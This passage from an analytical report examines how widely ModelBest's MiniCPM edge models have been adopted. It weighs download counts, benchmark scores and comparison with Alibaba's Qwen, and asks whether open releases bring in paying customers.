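Their estimate depends on the strong assumption that owners choose the degree of openness that is best for them. They set the costs so that their model would reproduce the openness owners had actually chosen, then worked out how much of the reward must come later. They did not look at any company's accounts. If some companies publish models for prestige or to attract staff, or misjudge the benefits, the method could count that as long-term value. The researchers call their estimates preliminary.

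Opening a model probably costs ModelBest less at first than it costs the average company. Much of what an owner gives up is income from cloud access, and a car maker that needs a model to work in a tunnel would not buy cloud access instead. But ModelBest may also gain less in the long term, because a model that runs offline sends nothing back to its maker unless the user or manufacturer arranges it. Yao expects edge models to benefit from feedback close to the user and from sights and sounds that people would never upload. He did not explain how ModelBest could learn from such data while keeping its promise that private information stays on the device.

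Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, is more worried about the present. DeepTech reported in November 2026 that he had recently asked on social media whether open models had reached their darkest hour. He thinks there are too many new models, that fear of security risks is making developers more cautious about publishing, and that large closed-model companies are using their lower costs to compete for the customers open models once served best. He advises developers to stop chasing parameter counts and rankings and quickly work out how to make money. Wang now works for Inferact, a company that helps people run open models, so he benefits when open models are widely used, whoever develops them.

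Cheap closed models should put less pressure on ModelBest's market, since a car without a signal can't use a cloud model at any price. An oversupply of free models is a bigger threat, because a car maker can test a dozen as easily as one. Wang also thinks today's open models would be good enough even if nobody improved them. If device makers come to agree, they will have little reason to pay for ModelBest's next model, and the company will have to earn its money from the engineering around its models.

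## How widely have the MiniCPM models been taken up?

ModelBest reports that downloads of MiniCPM models passed 50 million in August 2026. The models score at or near the top for their size in independent tests. The number of people who use them is much harder to establish. Alibaba's Qwen leads by a wide margin on the one measure of adoption that compares the large model families.

### From one million downloads to 50 million

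The earliest total, one million downloads for the MiniCPM series, is on the 2024 slides that Siemens hosts. The slides mention a French model released on 17 October 2024, so the figure probably dates from that autumn or winter, about nine months after the first MiniCPM came out.

The later total comes from the letter to staff by Li, Liu and the other co-founders, which 智东西 published in full on 26 August 2026. ModelBest announced the same figure publicly that day, according to IT之家's *面壁智能：MiniCPM 系列开源模型全球累计下载量突破 5000 万次* (2026).

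The two totals may not cover the same things. The slide refers to "project downloads" and links to two code repositories, one for the text models and one for the models that read images. The letter gives a worldwide total and says the series covers text, vision and speech. It is unclear whether "speech" includes VoxCPM, a speech model that OpenBMB publishes under a separate name. ModelBest also did not say which download sites it had counted.

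Fifty million downloads over the roughly 31 months from February 2024 to August 2026 average about 1.6 million a month. If the slide is right, only one million of them came in the first nine months, and the other 49 million came in the next 22 months, at about 2.2 million a month.

### What a download count records

Hugging Face, where OpenBMB publishes its models, measures downloads by counting requests to its servers. A model usually has several files, so the site counts requests for only one, normally the small configuration file that a program reads before loading the weights. It includes requests that only check whether the file has changed. A developer who restarts a program every morning can therefore add a download a day without fetching the weights again, and an automated test that starts on a machine with no saved files adds one every time it runs.

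The count can also be too low. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand computers, and the Samsung phones that come with MiniCPM preinstalled don't add to the count.

The download count for MiniCPM5-2B rose quickly. OpenBMB's page for the model showed 2,879 downloads two days after its release. By 16 September, six days later, OpenBMB's list of models showed 272,000. The version for Apple computers had 49,700 downloads and 40 likes. Most users never click "like", but a ratio of more than a thousand downloads to one like hints that programs made many of the downloads.

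The monthly counts are still large enough to make the company's total believable. OpenBMB's page for *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, the small image-reading model from May, showed 674,351 downloads in the month to 22 August. The eight versions of MiniCPM5-2B in OpenBMB's September list together had about 454,000 after little more than a week. These add up to about 1.1 million, although the periods differ and downloads are probably higher than usual in the weeks after a release. OpenBMB has 173 models on the site, and the other 164 or so could account for much of the rest of the company's total.

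Other sites could account for the rest. OpenBMB also publishes most of its models on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. FlagOS, a Chinese project that adapts models to different chips, offers versions of MiniCPM5-2B for nine kinds of chip on both sites. Ollama, a popular program for running models on home computers, offers MiniCPM in its own library.

Outsiders also make copies of the models. *MiniCPM5 1B*, for example, has the original weights of the 1-billion-parameter model and two small changes that prepare it for an image-reading part its maker hopes to add later. Downloads of such copies appear under the maker's account. ModelBest's announcement gives no breakdown of the 50 million downloads, so it is impossible to tell whether that figure includes them.

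### Stars, software and outside work

MiniCPM was not OpenBMB's most popular project at the time of the 2024 slides, measured by GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that any user can give a project. The slides list 12,352 stars for MiniCPM and more than 20,000 for ChatDev, an OpenBMB project in which several AI agents act as a small software company. The MiniCPM figure could be for either of its two repositories or for both together.

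Common software supports the models well. OpenBMB gives instructions for running MiniCPM5-1B in vLLM and SGLang, which companies use on servers, and in llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, which suit personal computers. Five fine-tuning tools also work with it. MiniCPM5 uses the same internal design as Meta's Llama, so software that can load a Llama model can load MiniCPM5 without new code. This support is therefore weaker evidence of demand than it would be if developers had needed to write code for MiniCPM5.

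The models with unusual designs are a better test of uptake. MiniCPM-SALA, the model for very long inputs, runs in Hugging Face's Transformers library, but OpenBMB tells developers who use SGLang to install OpenBMB's modified copy of it. OpenBMB, SGLang and the chipmaker Nvidia also offered more than $100,000 in prizes to people who could make the model run faster. SGLang does include a component written specifically to read MiniCPM5's format for calling tools, though OpenBMB may have written it.

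Some outside researchers have built on the models. One example in the slides is BGE-MiniCPM, a model for ranking search results that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built on a MiniCPM text model. ModelBest says BGE-MiniCPM ranked Chinese results better than other models of its size.

OpenBMB's datasets may have spread further than its models. According to the slides, which cite Hugging Face's statistics, by late 2024 developers had used UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, in more than 1,000 models, and UltraChat, a collection of conversations, in more than 500. The two ranked fourth and seventh among datasets on the site. A developer could use either to train a model otherwise unrelated to MiniCPM, so MiniCPM's downloads would not reflect this influence.

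### Independent test scores

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. It sometimes revises the tests and their weights, so one model can have several scores. Reports on MiniCPM5-2B have cited scores of 23, 17 and 15.

Artificial Analysis (2026) explains two of these. The model scored 23 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 15 on version 4.2, and the firm warns against comparing the two. The 23 that 智东西 reported on release day is therefore from the older version. A 14 in these comparisons may be either the estimated score of Qwen3.5-4B on version 4.2 or the score of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B on the older version.

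The score of 17 comes from ModelBest's August announcement, before the weights were public. ModelBest said it was the highest for any model under 4 billion parameters. IT之家 does not give the benchmark version, but it was almost certainly not the May version, on which the smaller MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9.

| Index version | MiniCPM | Qwen | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, version not named | MiniCPM5-1B: 17.9 | Qwen3.5-2B: 16.3; Qwen3.5-0.8B: 10.5 | |
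| 4.1.1 | MiniCPM5-2B: 23 | | Granite 4.2 3B: 14; LFM2.5-2.6B: 11 |
| 4.2, September 2026 | MiniCPM5-2B: 15 | Qwen3.5-9B: 15; Qwen3.5-4B: 14 (both estimated) | Ling 3.0 Tiny: 16; Granite 4.2 3B: 11 |
| December 2026, probably 5 | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B: 11 | | Other edge models: mostly 2 to 8 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. The newest model scored 11 after Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, with new and harder tests, in late October, so its score can't be compared with the earlier 15. 新浪科技 reports that 11 is the highest score for any model under 20 billion parameters.

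MiniCPM5-2B's standing against its rivals also depends on the version. On 4.1.1 it beat Qwen3.5-9B, a model nearly four times its size. On 4.2 the two are level, and Ling 3.0 Tiny, another Chinese open model with about three times as many parameters as MiniCPM5-2B, is a point ahead. MiniCPM5-2B leads the open-weight models under 4 billion parameters on both versions, by four points on 4.2.

Its best results are on agent tasks. On a test of realistic office work, with human work as the baseline at 1,000, it scored 831, compared with 718 for Ling 3.0 Tiny and 204 for LFM2.5-2.6B, which is almost the same size. It did much worse at operating a computer through typed commands, completing 9 percent of the tasks, compared with 29 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

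On a test of factual knowledge, MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29 percent of the questions. It answered 8 percent of all the questions correctly, half as many as Qwen3.5-9B. But the test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so MiniCPM5-2B scored −12, far ahead of Qwen's −53. For a phone assistant, declining to answer is probably better than guessing.

### Li's comparison with GPT-4o

In 2024 Li predicted that edge models would be as capable as GPT-4 by the end of 2026. 网易 reports that when journalists asked him about this in June 2026, he said it had already happened. His evidence was that MiniCPM5-1B had nearly matched GPT-4o on the index, a comparison he credited to researchers in the open-source community. GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4.

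Li's figure of 17.6 for his own model is close to the published one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives 17.9 for the model when it answers without first reasoning step by step. The difference could come from a change to the index, or Li's figure could be for the reasoning mode.

Models with similar total scores can still have different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* lists separate results for the reasoning mode. The model scored 81 percent on a simulation of a telephone company's customer service, in which it has to use tools to solve a caller's problem. It scored 27.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, where guessing would give 25 percent. It scored 6 percent on questions about long documents and zero on research-level physics and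 the harder computer tasks.

MiniCPM5-1B's total thus comes largely from using tools and following instructions, skills that developers have trained for much more heavily since GPT-4o came out. Li's comparison is good evidence that a model small enough for almost any phone can now do some jobs that needed a very large model in 2024, but not that it could replace GPT-4o for answering chemistry questions.

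### MiniCPM beside Qwen

Qwen's lead in adoption is clearest in the number of derivative models, which other developers make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging published weights. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 the site had more than 113,000 models based on Qwen, the most of any family, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. The article covers many Chinese developers, including start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax, but does not mention ModelBest or OpenBMB.

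The size of the gap is unknown without a matching count for MiniCPM. The number of derivatives is also a poor measure of fame. DeepSeek has more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, yet it had about a nineteenth as many derivatives as Qwen. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's best-known models are too large for most developers to fine-tune. MiniCPM models are small enough, but Qwen also comes in small sizes.

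ModelBest itself builds on Qwen. MiniCPM-V 4.6, which had 674,351 downloads in a month, combines Qwen3.5-0.8B with a separate network that processes images. It scored 12.7 on the index in May, about two points more than the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The available download figures don't allow a comparison of the two families. The state television programme 焦点访谈 reported in August 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the largest platform for open models, more than any other country's. It gave no figures for individual developers. ModelBest's figure of 50 million downloads can't be converted into a share of the platform's total, because it covers two and a half years and may include other sites.

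eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reviews OpenBMB's figures, in which MiniCPM5-2B beat the larger Qwen3.5-4B on all five tests of code reasoning and all three of tool use. Qwen won all five tests of general knowledge and three of the four with very long inputs. On tests of repairing real software, MiniCPM led by 46.4 to 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen led by 28.2 to 14.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenBMB ran most of these tests itself, as eWeek points out, though it would have had little reason to invent the results that favour Qwen.

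A developer choosing between the two small models would therefore have good reasons to pick either. Qwen's much larger following is a further advantage, because a developer who gets stuck is more likely to find that someone else has already solved the problem.

### Do downloads lead to contracts?

The only direct evidence that the open models brought in customers is Yao Yuan's remark that many had tried one before contacting the company. In their August letter, Li and his co-founders mention the 50 million downloads in the same sentence as the cars and phones that run their models, but do not claim that one led to the other. Both could have grown simply because the models improved.

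A manufacturer can make heavy use of an open model without becoming a customer of the model's developer. BOE, a large Chinese screen maker, built a system on a Chinese open model, which 焦点访谈 did not name, and now uses the system in factories across the country. Jiang Xingqun, a senior vice-president at BOE, said one advantage was that the model was free. BOE could also adapt the model closely to its own work and keep its data inside the company. ModelBest offers its customers much the same benefits, but BOE says it developed the system itself.
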